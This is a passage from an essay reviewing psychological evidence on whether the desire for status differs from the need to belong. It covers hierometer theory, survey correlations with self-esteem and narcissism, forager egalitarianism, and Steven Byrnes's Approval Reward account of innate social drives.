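It sometimes makes sense to give way in a status contest, because losing can bring anything from embarrassment to death. The paper compares this to poker, in which a sensible player raises the bet with good cards and folds with bad ones. High status is like a good hand because the abilities and resources that earned it will probably help in the next contest too. Low status suggests that a person lacks those advantages and would do better to avoid the contest.

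Hierometer theory also differs from sociometer theory in the behavior it predicts. In sociometer theory, people who lack acceptance try to get more of it, whereas in hierometer theory, people who lack status feel bad and compete less. An older account by Jerome Barkow also links self-esteem to standing, but the paper interprets it as implying that people who lose status try harder to get it back.

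The paper tests these predictions with online surveys of 626 and 680 adults. People with higher self-esteem reported behaving more assertively, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.39 in the two surveys, and the link was stronger for narcissism, at 0.62 and 0.50. This fits hierometer theory better than Barkow's account, under which people with low self-regard should be more assertive. But the surveys measured everything at one time, so the explanation may instead be that assertive people gain more status and think better of themselves as a result.

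Even if hierometer theory is correct, it does not establish that status is a fundamental motive. It describes how people adjust their pursuit of status to their chances of getting it, and more or less assumes that they desire it. It also does not count against such a desire, even though one would expect people who lack something they need to try harder to get it. A deer that smells a wolf stops grazing without becoming any less hungry, and someone who gives way in an argument may likewise want status as much as ever and only doubt that they can get it.

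The effort a person puts into competing is then an unreliable measure of how much they want to win, and so is what they say they want. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which people generally preferred a high rank in teams but chose a lower one when they believed the group expected it. Such beliefs may also explain the finding that many people do not want the highest rank in their group.

### Rank, money and dominance

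Some of the review's evidence is hard to interpret because it uses formal rank and local income as stand-ins for status. In one study of industrial plants, employees lower in the hierarchy had more depression and more stomach ulcers. They may have suffered from a lack of respect, but they probably also had less pay and less say over their own work. Anderson and colleagues advise caution about such studies because formal rank also brings power. The same caution applies to income, because someone who earns more than the neighbours may have a higher standing among them but can also outbid them for a house.

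Some studies avoid this problem by asking people to choose between status and money. In a survey of 1,500 office workers in 2000, seven out of ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title. File clerks, for example, liked the title "data storage specialist". The survey respondents did not actually have to give up any money, but Huberman, Loch and Önçüler (2004) found that participants in five countries did so in an experiment where status took the form of applause. Applause brings neither power nor income, though it may feel like acceptance as well as respect.

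The review's exclusion of dominance is easier to defend as a definition than as a way of finding out what people want. *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) supports the definition. In the study, 2,751 people in 14 nations rated how 240 traits, acts and events affect a person's status. Separately, 515 Americans judged what each item revealed about a person's ability and willingness to benefit or harm others. Items that suggested a person could and would benefit others raised status. Once the researchers controlled for this, the ability to harm others made a small difference to men's status but no reliable difference to women's, and the willingness to harm made no reliable difference for either.

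So people do not seem to respect someone merely for being dangerous. But Durkee and colleagues studied whom people grant status to, not who wants it or what else they might accept in its place. Anderson and colleagues themselves suggest that some people may turn to intimidation because they have failed to win respect. If being feared can make up for not being respected, those people may want a position above others, with respect as only one way to get it.

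Violence is just as hard to interpret, though the review treats it as a reaction to losing status. In some communities people admire toughness, so a man who fights back may be defending their respect for him. In other cases he may only want his opponent to fear him. Homicide records are unlikely to show which motive he had.

### Evidence from other cultures

Anderson and colleagues describe cross-cultural research on status as "scant". It includes the survey of respect and well-being in 123 countries, but much of the rest measures organizational rank or local income in a modest number of industrial economies, so it has the weaknesses of those stand-ins for status. Torelli and colleagues (2014) studied more directly how people seek status. They found that Americans who wanted a supervisor's respect tried to convey competence, while people in Latin American countries tried to convey warmth,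 for example by helping coworkers with personal problems after hours. Anderson and colleagues treat this as one desire that people pursue in different ways. But when people seek respect by being warm, the desire for status is especially hard to distinguish from the desire for acceptance.

The review has only a few examples from small-scale societies. Chiefs on the Pacific Northwest Coast competed for prestige by giving away possessions in ceremonies called potlatches. Among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Amazon, men who earn more money spend a larger share of it on conspicuous items such as watches and radios. But the Northwest Coast societies already had chiefs, and the Tsimane' have become part of a market economy, so people who have no chiefs and seem to want none would be a harder test.

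### Egalitarian foragers

Some hunter-gatherers live in small mobile bands in which nobody can give orders to other adults. The !Kung of the Kalahari are the best-known example. In a 1969 essay, the anthropologist Richard Lee described buying a very large ox for their Christmas feast and hearing from one person after another that it was a bag of bones. The ox turned out to be fat, and everyone ate well. A !Kung man later explained that people always belittle a hunter's kill, because a young man who brings in a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, and his pride may one day lead him to kill somebody.

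If these people have no desire for status, the status hypothesis is false, because a fundamental motive must be universal. Another anthropologist, Christopher Boehm, drew the opposite conclusion from such customs, most fully in his book *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). He argued that foragers deliberately maintain their equality. When someone tries to rise above the rest, the others criticise or ridicule him, ignore his orders, or leave him behind, and in extreme cases they kill him. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the group as a whole dominates anyone who tries to dominate it. He inferred that the desire to be above others must exist in these societies, since otherwise nobody would need to keep suppressing it.

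This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that most people want to lead. A band might need its customs only to restrain an occasional bully, just as laws against arson are needed even if few people want to burn down houses. In 1982 the anthropologist James Woodburn, who worked with the Hadza of Tanzania, emphasised other causes of equality. People in such societies can find their own food, have their own weapons and can leave a camp whenever they like, so would-be leaders control little that others need. These conditions could keep a band equal however many of its members want to rule.

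The customs may also be aimed at something other than status. The !Kung explanation concerns a hunter who comes to see himself as a chief and might turn violent, which is closer to dominance than to freely given respect. Boehm's evidence would then support a widespread desire to dominate, which Anderson and colleagues set aside, and would leave open how much people want respect. Foragers can respect a skill such as hunting without obeying the person who has it. A good hunter who makes light of that skill may be seeking respect in the only way the band allows, or may just want to eat and keep the peace. To tell which, researchers would have to find out whether good hunters in such bands care what others think of their skill once they are sure of their food and their place in the camp.

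## The view that one drive for approval produces both

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the desire to be liked and the desire to be admired come from the same innate drive. He calls it Approval Reward, because it makes other people's approval rewarding in itself. On this view, Felix wants admiration for its own sake, not in order to belong. But he has no separate drive for status, because the mechanism that makes him enjoy his colleagues' respect also makes Nora enjoy their affection.

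Byrnes wants to understand human social drives well enough to decide which, if any, to build into a machine. He has developed his account in blog posts since 2022 and supports it mainly with everyday examples and what neuroscientists know about other drives, such as hunger.

### Innate rewards and learned wants

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, divides the brain into two systems. One includes the cortex and learns almost everything it contains during a person's life. The other consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits come from the genes. These circuits produce innate reward signals, which make eating when hungry feel good and pain feel bad. AI researchers use a similar division in reinforcement learning, where a programmer writes a rule for giving out rewards and the program learns whatever behaviour earns them. In the same way, a child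 who enjoys a bun when hungry can learn to want to go back to the bakery that sold it.

This division makes it hard to explain an innate desire for anything abstract. Byrnes (2022), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. To understand the remark, you need concepts of Rita, politics and stupidity, all of which your cortex learned. The remark hurts even though the genes cannot specify in advance which brain cells will represent Rita's low opinion of you. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. Anyone who believes in an innate desire for status or an innate need to belong has to solve it.

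### How Approval Reward works

Suppose Felix's manager finishes reading his report, looks up at him and smiles. According to Byrnes, the following happens within about a second:

1. Innate detectors in Felix's brainstem respond to her face and eyes, and register that he is attending to another person.
2. His attention briefly leaves his own bodily feelings. If his brain represents a feeling at that moment, it is the one he associates with her, which is pleasure.
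3. His hypothalamus or brainstem registers that she seems pleased. It has no concept of a manager or a report, but it already has a signal for Felix's own pleasure and can use the same signal for hers.
4. Her pleasure then becomes rewarding to Felix if his brain treats her as a friend, and unpleasant if it treats her as an enemy.
5. The more important the encounter feels, the stronger the effect. Byrnes identifies this importance with a brief jump in physiological arousal, the bodily alertness that comes with a racing heart.

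The reward is roughly the product of three quantities: how pleased the other person seems, how important the encounter feels, and a number that is positive for friends and negative for enemies.

These steps explain why Felix wants his manager to be pleased, but not why he wants her to be pleased with *him*. Byrnes's explanation is that the circuit responds most strongly when someone looks Felix in the eye or calls out to him, and at those moments the other person is almost always thinking about him. So Felix gets most of the reward when people feel good about him, and he learns to want that. When the circuit responds to people who are not thinking about him, it produces compassion for friends and spite towards enemies.

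The other person does not have to be present. Someone afraid of spiders tenses up on hearing that one is behind them, because the brain has learned to connect the idea of a spider with the innate reaction. In the same way, Felix can get a weaker reward by imagining his manager's approval. Byrnes thinks that this is what people feel when they are proud of themselves, and that many people imagine approval in this way thousands of times a day, often without noticing.

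### Whose approval counts most

A compliment can mean much more from a hero than from a stranger. In June 2024 Byrnes thought that other people's approval was rewarding in proportion to how much one liked or admired them. By November he had changed his mind, and in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he argues that the reward depends on how important the encounter feels. For example, a person may feel equally friendly towards a boss and a neighbour, but will probably react more strongly to the boss's approval.

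Approval from people we admire still tends to matter more, because meeting them usually feels important. They can hurt our self-esteem, and if they reject us we lose something we enjoy. But a person can also seem important for other reasons. For example, Byrnes suggests that people react to height because a tall person could be dangerous in a fight.

An encounter can feel important even when little depends on it. Byrnes says he would be happier to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than to learn that an obscure official did, even though the official could do more for his career. If people wanted approval only for its practical benefits, the official's opinion should matter more to him.

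### From approval to status

Byrnes derives several familiar kinds of behaviour directly from Approval Reward:

- *Credit-seeking and blame-avoidance.* People feel good about those who help them and bad about those who harm them. The drive therefore makes people want to help, but also to claim credit, flatter others and hide mistakes.
- *Status-seeking.* People may also be glad to see someone who has done nothing for them lately, simply because they think well of that person. Being the object of this general good opinion is rewarding, so people seek prestige.
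- *Norm-following.* People behave in ways that their friends and idols would approve of. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, because they care much more about what the seventeen-year-olds think.

Byrnes does not regard any of these as a means to another. If Nora brings a colleague good news, Byrnes thinks that the colleague's happiness is itself the reward and that any gain in Nora's standing is incidental. One could instead say that she does it so that the colleague will think more highly of her in future, and Byrnes admits that the two explanations predict nearly the same behaviour.

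They differ more when someone defends a principle and expects to be despised for it. This is a poor way to gain status, but Byrnes can explain it as the person imagining the approval of someone they admire, even a fictional character. The explanation has the same weakness as the belonging view, whose defenders can always suppose another audience. If the audience can be imaginary, it is even harder to say what behaviour would count against the theory.

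Approval Reward alone also cannot explain all of this behaviour. One reader pointed out that people would punish rule-breakers to win approval only if they already expected others to approve, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that it could start with ordinary conflicts of interest. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each may get angry with the other for standing in her way. People then learn that anger at a behaviour signals opposition to it, and can show anger to impress others who oppose it. This is plausible, but the first step relies on hostility rather than a desire for approval.

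### How Byrnes's view changed

Byrnes has changed his mind about status, so people can quote him on either side of the dispute. In December 2023 he argued that people have an innate "status drive", meaning a drive for prestige. In June 2024, Byrnes, in *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, renamed it the "drive to feel liked / admired". He explained that status-seeking as a whole was more complicated, and probably involved at least two innate drives as well as learned strategies.

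That November he proposed that this drive came from the same circuit that produces compassion. A year later he called it Approval Reward and treated the desire for status as only one of its effects. In May 2026 he added a note to the June 2024 post, writing that he was more confident than ever that an innate drive makes people want to feel liked or admired, but that this drive led just as directly to credit-seeking and norm-following. He has also said that status itself is too abstract to be an innate goal, because genes could not specify it that precisely.

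Throughout these changes, Byrnes has held that people want others' good opinion for its own sake, but he no longer believes that the brain has a special reward for status. So he agrees with Anderson and colleagues that people do not seek prestige only to belong, but disagrees with them if a separate motive requires a separate mechanism. He changed his view mostly by thinking through how a brain could produce the behaviour, not in response to new experiments.

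### Could people simply learn to want status?

Byrnes rejects the idea that everyone learns to want status from experience of its practical benefits, without an innate drive, which he calls "convergent learning". Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them nothing else. Adults everywhere want it too, but some want it far more than others. He thinks this pattern fits an innate drive better than a useful learned habit, because people differ in their innate sensitivity to pain, while nearly everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails.

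A reader of the December 2023 post was not persuaded, arguing that infants depend on adults for everything and so have every reason to learn early that other people's opinions matter. He suggested that people may find a celebrity's attention exciting because it might lead to some benefit, and said that he felt no emotions about status himself. Byrnes replied that an innate drive can be so weak in some people that it has no noticeable effect.

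The reader's first point is good, because a desire that starts early need not be innate if the relevant experience also starts early. The argument from individual differences is not decisive either. People's experiences of praise and neglect differ much more than their experiences of itching, so learning could also produce large differences. If an innate drive can be too weak to notice, a few people with no interest in status are not much evidence against it.

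In 2025 Byrnes added an argument about how learning works. He thinks people do something either because an innate reward regularly follows within a second or so, or because they consciously have a further goal in mind, as when someone goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. People who enjoy a compliment are rarely thinking about its long-term benefits, so he concludes that the compliment must immediately produce an innate reward. This is his strongest argument if he is right about learning, but a critic who thinks the brain can connect actions with much later rewards has no reason to accept it.

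### Is being liked the same as being admired?

Byrnes's phrase "liked / admired" combines two opinions that psychologists measure separately. By his definition, Beth likes or admires Alice if Beth's brain responds positively to the thought of Alice as a person with beliefs and desires. He expects Beth to enjoy Alice's company, take an interest in her opinions and defer to her. That describes how a fan treats her favourite singer, but not how people in the office treat Nora or Felix.

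Another reader made a similar objection to the 2023 version. A whole class can be fond of a modest, helpful student who doesn't have high status. A politician can have high status even among people who can't stand him.

But being liked and having status can be different things in Byrnes's theory, as long as both affect the same reward signal. In his model, the hypothalamus or brainstem detects that someone feels good about Felix but does not distinguish affection from respect. Nora and Felix could then have the same drive but have learned different ways to satisfy it. Perhaps, when they were children, people smiled at Nora for her jokes and at Felix for his correct answers.

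If affection and respect produce the same reward, it is unclear why anyone with plenty of one would still miss the other. Byrnes could say that people learn to want the particular kind of approval that has rewarded them before, but then learning would account for some of what the drive was meant to explain.

The theory also explains only part of the need to belong, because Byrnes attributes loneliness, love and the wish to be around other people to other brain circuits. Approval Reward explains why Nora wants her colleagues to be fond of her, but not why she would miss them on a long holiday.

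### A circuit that nobody has found

Byrnes acknowledges that the theory is speculative, and in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he describes his accounts of particular social instincts as oversimplified at best. He bases some of the details on hunger. Researchers have found one group of cells in the hypothalamus that is active when an animal is hungry and another that is active when it is full, and each group inhibits the other. Byrnes expects "friend" and "enemy" to work the same way, but as far as he knows, nobody has found the corresponding cells. The human hypothalamus is small and deep inside the brain, which makes it hard to study with scanners.

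Byrnes suggests that researchers first find the cells that detect faces or other signs of another person, then trace their connections and study each cell group they lead to. There is no direct evidence yet that a single circuit makes both affection and respect rewarding. Byrnes likes the idea partly because it is a simple explanation for so much, but he acknowledges that evolution could just as well have produced two, three or seven circuits.

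### Dominance and the case of sociopaths

Byrnes attributes the pursuit of prestige mainly to Approval Reward, and the pursuit of dominance mainly to a separate "drive to feel feared". The second drive would use a similar circuit, except that the rewarding signal is another person's fear or submission. It could have evolved because an animal whose rivals submit to it gets food and mates without fighting. Byrnes has worked out this part of his theory in much less detail.

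His test case is sociopaths, people who feel little guilt or concern for others. He thinks many of them have unusually low physiological arousal, which would weaken both compassion and Approval Reward. If so, they should care little about being liked or admired, though some might still enjoy being feared. As evidence, he cites the psychologist Martha Stout, who regards appeals for pity as the best sign of a sociopath. Being pitied is a good way to get favours, but most people dislike it because it is the opposite of being admired. Someone without Approval Reward would not have that reason to avoid it.

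This evidence is weak. Stout relies on what her patients told her about people who had harmed them, and even someone who longs for admiration may ask for pity when it is useful. The theory also has an internal problem, because in Byrnes's 2024 sketch arousal strengthens both the drive to feel feared and the desire for approval, so low arousal should weaken both. For dominance-seeking to survive low arousal, the drive to feel feared would have to depend less on arousal than the sketch suggests, or be unusually strong in some sociopaths to begin with.

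Byrnes's theory still differs from the other two views in what it predicts about a person who hardly cares about being liked. It implies that this person's desire for prestige will be weak but that the desire for dominance may be strong. According to the status hypothesis, the person may want respect as much as anyone. On the belonging view, at least as Baumeister and Leary extend it to power, the person should care little about either prestige or power.

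*Climbing the Dark Ladder*, which measures psychopathy alongside the desires for status and inclusion, comes close to the study needed to test this. Researchers would also have to distinguish wanting to be respected from wanting to be feared, and wanting to be liked from just wanting company. The test would work best for people in whom the whole drive is weak, because Byrnes could explain ordinary differences between wanting affection and wanting respect by saying that different situations trigger the same circuit in different people. He gives a similar explanation for why some people have more compassion than desire for approval.

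## What feeling accepted and feeling respected each predict

Byrnes's theory allows that people can tell affection from respect even if a single mechanism makes both rewarding. Psychologists can check, without knowing anything about the brain, whether people do tell them apart and whether each goes with different feelings and behaviour. They have done so mainly by giving adults questionnaires.

### How researchers ask about acceptance and respect

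Huo, Binning and Molina published one such questionnaire in 2010. In *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?*, Mahadevan and colleagues extended it to ten statements about status and ten about acceptance. Each begins "Most of the time I feel that people…", and participants rate their agreement from 1 to 5. The status statements include "respect my achievements", "value my opinions and ideas", "look up to me" and "consider me a high-status individual". The acceptance statements include "like me as a person", "feel warmly towards me" and "include me in their social activities". Felix would agree with most of the status statements, and Nora with most of the acceptance statements.

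To test whether participants distinguished acceptance from status, Mahadevan and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 940 adults from more than 60 countries, whom they recruited online. They then ran a factor analysis, which groups statements that the same people tend to agree with, without using the researchers' own lists. Nine of the ten acceptance statements formed one group, and eight of the ten status statements formed another.

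The core of the status group is closer to rank than to the kind of respect that everyone can have at once. A statement's loading shows how closely the answers to it follow the rest of its group. The highest loadings were for "see me as an important person" (0.80), "consider me a high-status individual" (0.78) and "look up to me" (0.71). "Respect my achievements" had a loading of only 0.44, and "value my opinions and ideas" only 0.37. Mahadevan and colleagues weighted each statement equally when they calculated scores, so a high status score can mean that a person feels respected, feels above other people, or both.

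The remaining three statements, "approve of how I live my life", "think well of how I conduct myself" and "approve of my behavior", formed a separate group. The researchers had meant the first two to measure status and the third to measure acceptance. They dropped all three, which made the two scales cleaner. But these statements were the closest to plain approval, so we cannot tell from the results what feeling approved of predicts.

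That is unfortunate for anyone who wants to test Byrnes's theory, but the third group is not evidence against it, because the theory is about what people find rewarding and the factor analysis sorted their beliefs about how others see them. The three statements are also worded so similarly that they might have been grouped together anyway.

### Well-being goes with both

Several teams have found that acceptance and respect are each associated with well-being. Mahadevan and colleagues report that Huo, Binning and Molina (2010) found that the two contributed independently to psychological well-being and to public engagement. Anderson, Kraus and colleagues (2012) found that people who were more respected and admired in their face-to-face groups, such as friends or coworkers, were more satisfied with their lives and had more positive and fewer negative emotions.

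Anderson, Kraus and colleagues attributed these effects to feelings of power and of social acceptance. If they are right, some of the benefit of being respected comes from feeling accepted, as the belonging view would predict. Probably not all of it does, because status still predicted well-being when acceptance was held constant.

The 123-country survey that Louis Tay and Ed Diener published in 2011 has by far the widest reach. Positive feelings were most closely associated with social needs and respect, and negative feelings with respect, autonomy and basic needs such as food. This is evidence that respect matters almost everywhere, but not evidence that high rank does.

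Marc Fournier (2009) studied a hierarchy that had formed naturally in a boys' school. According to *How Does Social Status Relate to Self-Esteem and Emotion?* (Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, 2022), boys with more prominence, respect and influence had higher self-esteem and less depression, even after Fournier controlled for social support and attachment security. The participants were not adults, and these controls do not hold acceptance by classmates constant, because a boy can have devoted parents and two loyal friends while most of his classmates dislike him.

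In their own surveys, Mahadevan and colleagues found that people who felt respected reported less depression, anxiety and shame, but not less guilt. This makes sense if status is about how other people see us, since we can feel guilty about something nobody else knows about. However, feeling unaccepted might be linked to shame in the same way.

Respect might also predict well-being only because respected people tend to have more money and better jobs. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, in *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer*, compared feeling respected with having these advantages in five studies with 2,018 participants. Feeling respected, admired and important predicted self-esteem more strongly than income, education and occupation did, and it statistically accounted for the link between those advantages and self-esteem. This counts against the idea that respect matters only as a sign of resources.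 But we would expect a similar result anyway, because feeling respected and self-esteem are both matters of opinion, and cheerful people tend to rate both highly. Cheerfulness has much less effect on the income people report.

Feeling accepted and feeling respected both seem to improve life satisfaction, depression and self-esteem, so these outcomes are poorly suited to distinguishing the need to belong from the desire for status. An outcome associated with only one of the two feelings would be more useful.

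### Self-esteem follows both, but narcissism follows status

Hierometer theory holds that self-esteem and narcissism track a person's status, so both are relevant here. Mahadevan and colleagues measured them in the same 940 adults, using statements such as "I feel that I have a number of good qualities" for self-esteem and a 16-item questionnaire for narcissism. At first sight, both outcomes were related to both status and acceptance. Self-esteem correlated at 0.50 with each, while narcissism correlated at 0.37 with status and 0.21 with acceptance.

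But people who felt respected also tended to feel accepted, with a correlation of 0.57. If acceptance were linked to narcissism only because accepted people also tend to feel respected, the two should correlate at about 0.57 × 0.37, or 0.21, which is the correlation the researchers found. When they held status constant, the correlation fell to 0.01. If status were instead linked to narcissism only through acceptance, the two should correlate at about 0.57 × 0.21, or 0.12. The actual correlation was 0.37, and it was still 0.31 with acceptance held constant.

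For self-esteem, the partial correlations were 0.30 with status and 0.31 with acceptance.

Mahadevan and colleagues then repeated the survey with 627 adults in the United States, having registered their predictions and planned analysis in advance. They used different questionnaires for both outcomes. The one for self-esteem had just four questions, such as "How do you feel about yourself?". The results were similar, and so were those of the two earlier surveys in *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*:

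| Survey | Self-esteem and status | Self-esteem and acceptance | Narcissism and status | Narcissism and acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*, first survey (626 adults) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*, second survey (680 adults) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| Mahadevan and colleagues, first survey (940 adults) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
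| Mahadevan and colleagues, second survey (627 adults) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

All the figures are partial correlations. Those in the first two rows also control for the other kind of self-regard (narcissism for self-esteem, and self-esteem for narcissism), so their exact size can't be compared with the rest.

The figure is −0.22 even though acceptance and narcissism had a slightly positive correlation (0.09) in that survey before the researchers controlled for anything. Status was so closely tied to both that one would expect a correlation of about 0.24 from that overlap alone. The actual correlation was lower because, among people who felt equally respected, those who felt better liked were less narcissistic.

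Mahadevan and colleagues suggest that this negative link appeared only in their second survey because of the questionnaire they used. Half of its items are about rivalry, the hostile side of narcissism, such as "I often get annoyed when I am criticized", while the 16-item questionnaire has only three that clearly belong to that side. They admit this is a guess, but it is a reasonable one, because people who resent criticism are often hard to like.

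### How much personality explains

People who are calm and outgoing may find it easier both to make friends and to like themselves, so in the survey of 940 adults, Mahadevan and colleagues also controlled for age, gender and five broad personality traits. The link between status and self-esteem weakened from 0.31 to 0.23, and that between acceptance and self-esteem from 0.33 to 0.16 (standardised regression coefficients, where 0 means no link). Emotional stability, at 0.33, predicted self-esteem better than status or acceptance did. The link between status and narcissism also weakened, from 0.36 to 0.26, while acceptance still had no link with narcissism.

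So personality could explain about half of the connection between acceptance and self-esteem. But years of acceptance may also make a person calmer and more outgoing. If so, controlling for personality removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

A fundamental motive has to be universal, but the links were not reliable in every group. Acceptance was not reliably linked to self-esteem among the least agreeable 15 per cent of participants or the oldest 13 per cent, and status was not reliably linked to it among the most extraverted 9 per cent. These exceptions do not show that disagreeable people have no need to belong. The researchers tested fourteen combinations of this kind for self-esteem alone, so one or two exceptions might have appeared by chance, and a link is harder to detect in a small part of a sample.

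### Could noisy measures create the difference?

All these results depend on holding one questionnaire score constant while looking at the other. This is a serious problem because, as Jacob Westfall and Tal Yarkoni pointed out in 2016, holding a noisy measure constant does not hold constant what it measures.

Two thermometers in the same office may each be slightly wrong in different ways. Together, their readings predict how many people will take off their jumpers better than either does alone, because each partly corrects the other's errors. Each reading therefore still predicts that number after controlling for the other, even though both thermometers measure the same temperature.

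The same thing could happen with acceptance and status. Suppose people have only one relevant feeling, that others think well of them, and it correlates at 0.5 with self-esteem. Two questionnaires measure this feeling, each with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores comes from the feeling and the rest is random noise. Then:

1. Each questionnaire correlates with the feeling itself at √0.7, or about 0.84.
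2. The two questionnaires correlate with each other at 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.7.
3. Each questionnaire correlates with self-esteem at 0.84 × 0.5, or about 0.42.

The partial correlation between one questionnaire and self-esteem, holding the other constant, is

(r₁ − r₁₂ × r₂) / √((1 − r₁₂²) × (1 − r₂²))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two questionnaires' correlations with self-esteem, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. In this example, that gives

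(0.42 − 0.7 × 0.42) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.42²)) ≈ 0.19

Each questionnaire thus seems to predict something the other does not, although both measure the same feeling. A larger sample makes the problem worse, because researchers become more certain that the 0.19 is not zero.

The questionnaires that Mahadevan and colleagues used seem to be better than this. In the survey of 940 adults, a standard index of reliability, based on how consistently people answer the statements within a scale, was 0.87 for status and 0.90 for acceptance. Two scales that reliable should correlate at about 0.88 if they measure a single feeling, but they correlated at 0.57. In the second survey, the correlation expected for a single feeling was about 0.92, and the actual correlation was 0.66.

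This is good evidence for two feelings, but the index can overstate reliability, because people may answer similar statements consistently only because of the wording. At the extreme, everything the two scales do not have in common could be noise, and their reliability would then be 0.57. In that case, a single feeling that correlates at about 0.66 with self-esteem would reproduce the results of the first survey almost perfectly. Each scale would correlate at 0.50 with self-esteem, and each partial correlation would be 0.30. The self-esteem results therefore cannot rule out a single feeling.

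The narcissism results are hard to explain if both scales measure one feeling. If one thermometer is more accurate than another, it should better predict jumpers, iced coffee and anything else that depends on the temperature. Similarly, if there were only one feeling, the ratio between the two scales' partial correlations should be nearly the same for every outcome. In the first survey the scales predicted self-esteem equally well, so they should have predicted narcissism about equally well too, but their partial correlations with it were 0.31 and 0.01. The second survey is even harder to explain, because two noisy measures of one feeling should have partial correlations with the same sign, and these were 0.40 and −0.22.

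Researchers can also deal with noise by estimating it. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that treat each statement as an imperfect sign of an underlying quality and then relate the qualities to one another. Mahadevan and colleagues fitted such models. In the first survey, the coefficients predicting self-esteem were 0.37 for status and 0.33 for acceptance, and those predicting narcissism were 0.37 for status and −0.01 for acceptance. In the second, the coefficients for status and acceptance were 0.56 and 0.41 when predicting self-esteem, and 0.21 and −0.14 when predicting narcissism. The pattern is the same as before, so random noise probably didn't cause it.

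### Do questions about narcissism overlap with questions about status?

A less technical worry is that narcissism might go with status because the two questionnaires are so similar. On the status questionnaire, participants say whether other people look up to them and see them as important. On the narcissism questionnaire, they can choose the option "I know that I am good because everybody keeps telling me so". People who like to make large claims about themselves will score highly on both, whether or not anybody respects them. The acceptance statements give them less to boast about, since being a nice person to have around is a more modest claim.

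Mahadevan and colleagues anticipated this worry. They checked each status statement separately and found that every one correlated with narcissism, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.35. They concluded correctly that no particular statement was responsible for the link, but the whole scale might overlap with narcissism, which would produce the same result. It would help to know which statements correlated most strongly. If they were "look up to me" and "consider me a high-status individual", and not "respect my achievements", then narcissism would be connected more with feeling superior than with feeling respected.

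Narcissism could also raise felt status, rather than respond to it as hierometer theory proposes. Mahadevan and colleagues cite research in which narcissists overrated their own competence and similar qualities but not their warmth. Such people may overestimate how much others respect them but not how much others like them. A survey at a single point in time cannot rule this out, which is one reason Mahadevan and colleagues then ran experiments with false feedback about status and acceptance.

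Even if overlap or self-flattery explains the whole link, participants still distinguished respect from affection. A man who exaggerates how much his colleagues admire him, but not how fond they are of him, must be able to tell the two apart. So the surveys support the claim that acceptance and status can be measured separately, though they are weaker evidence that narcissism tracks status.

### What follows acceptance but not status

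An outcome that goes with acceptance alone would be more useful to someone who hopes to build an agent that seeks acceptance but not status. Affiliative behaviour was such an outcome in the two surveys in *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*. Participants reported how often they did friendly things, such as complimenting or praising people, and unfriendly things, such as criticising them. Their score for affiliative behaviour was the difference between the two.

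Affiliative behaviour correlated with acceptance when status was held constant (0.30 in one survey and 0.32 in the other), but barely correlated with status when acceptance was held constant (0.06 and −0.04). Assertive behaviour correlated more strongly with status (0.28 and 0.26) than with acceptance (0.16 and 0.14).

The status scale predicted narcissism better than the acceptance scale did, while the acceptance scale better predicted friendliness. If one scale were simply a noisier measure of the same feeling, it should predict both traits less well. Together, these results make it very hard to defend the idea that feeling accepted and feeling respected are a single feeling.

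The finding's implications for motives are less clear. Being friendly may well lead to acceptance instead of the other way round, since people who praise others are more pleasant company than people who criticise them. The results also fit badly with sociometer theory, in which people with low self-esteem should work harder to be liked. In both surveys, people with *higher* self-esteem were friendlier (correlations of 0.25 and 0.21). Perhaps people who have gone without acceptance for a long time stop trying to get it.

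A need should affect how people feel as well as what they do, such as being friendly. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018), in *Where I Am and Where I Want to Be*, found that status and acceptance predicted lower anxiety about equally well (coefficients of −0.22 and −0.21), so anxiety does not help distinguish the two. The 680 participants appear to be the same people as in the second survey of 2016, so this result should not count as a separate confirmation.

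None of these surveys reports results for loneliness, which is the obvious outcome to test next. Felix might well be lonely however much his colleagues admire him, and Nora should not be, even if nobody asks for her advice. The problem of overlap would arise again, because a loneliness question about feeling left out is hard to distinguish from an acceptance question about whether people include you. It would be better to measure acceptance by asking the people around the participant.

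### Having something and wanting it

These correlations alone may not show what people want. If people feel bad without respect because they want it, then those who want respect most should feel worst without it. In *Where I Am and Where I Want to Be*, Mahadevan and colleagues tested this by also asking participants how much they wanted status and acceptance.

People who felt low in status tended to have lower self-esteem and higher anxiety, and this link was about as strong in people who strongly wanted status as in people who did not. The same was true of acceptance. People who more strongly wanted status or acceptance also tended to have lower self-esteem and higher anxiety, regardless of how much of it they felt they had.

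One explanation is that respect and acceptance are needs in the second of Sheldon's two senses, meaning that people require them to thrive whether or not they pursue them. Another is that the questions about what people wanted were poor measures. One of the statements about status was "Above all, I want to be successful", but a person might want success for the money or for the satisfaction of doing something well. A third is that some people take a gloomy view of everything, including themselves and what others think of them, in which case the correlations have little to do with needs.

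### Studies that follow people over time

Researchers can partly rule out gloominess by following the same people over time. Mahadevan and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which they tracked participants over several days and found that people's self-esteem and assertiveness rose and fell with how much status they felt they had. Lasting differences in temperament cannot explain this, because the study compares each person with himself or herself on other days. A bad mood could still explain it, since someone who wakes up miserable may feel worthless and imagine that colleagues are being dismissive.

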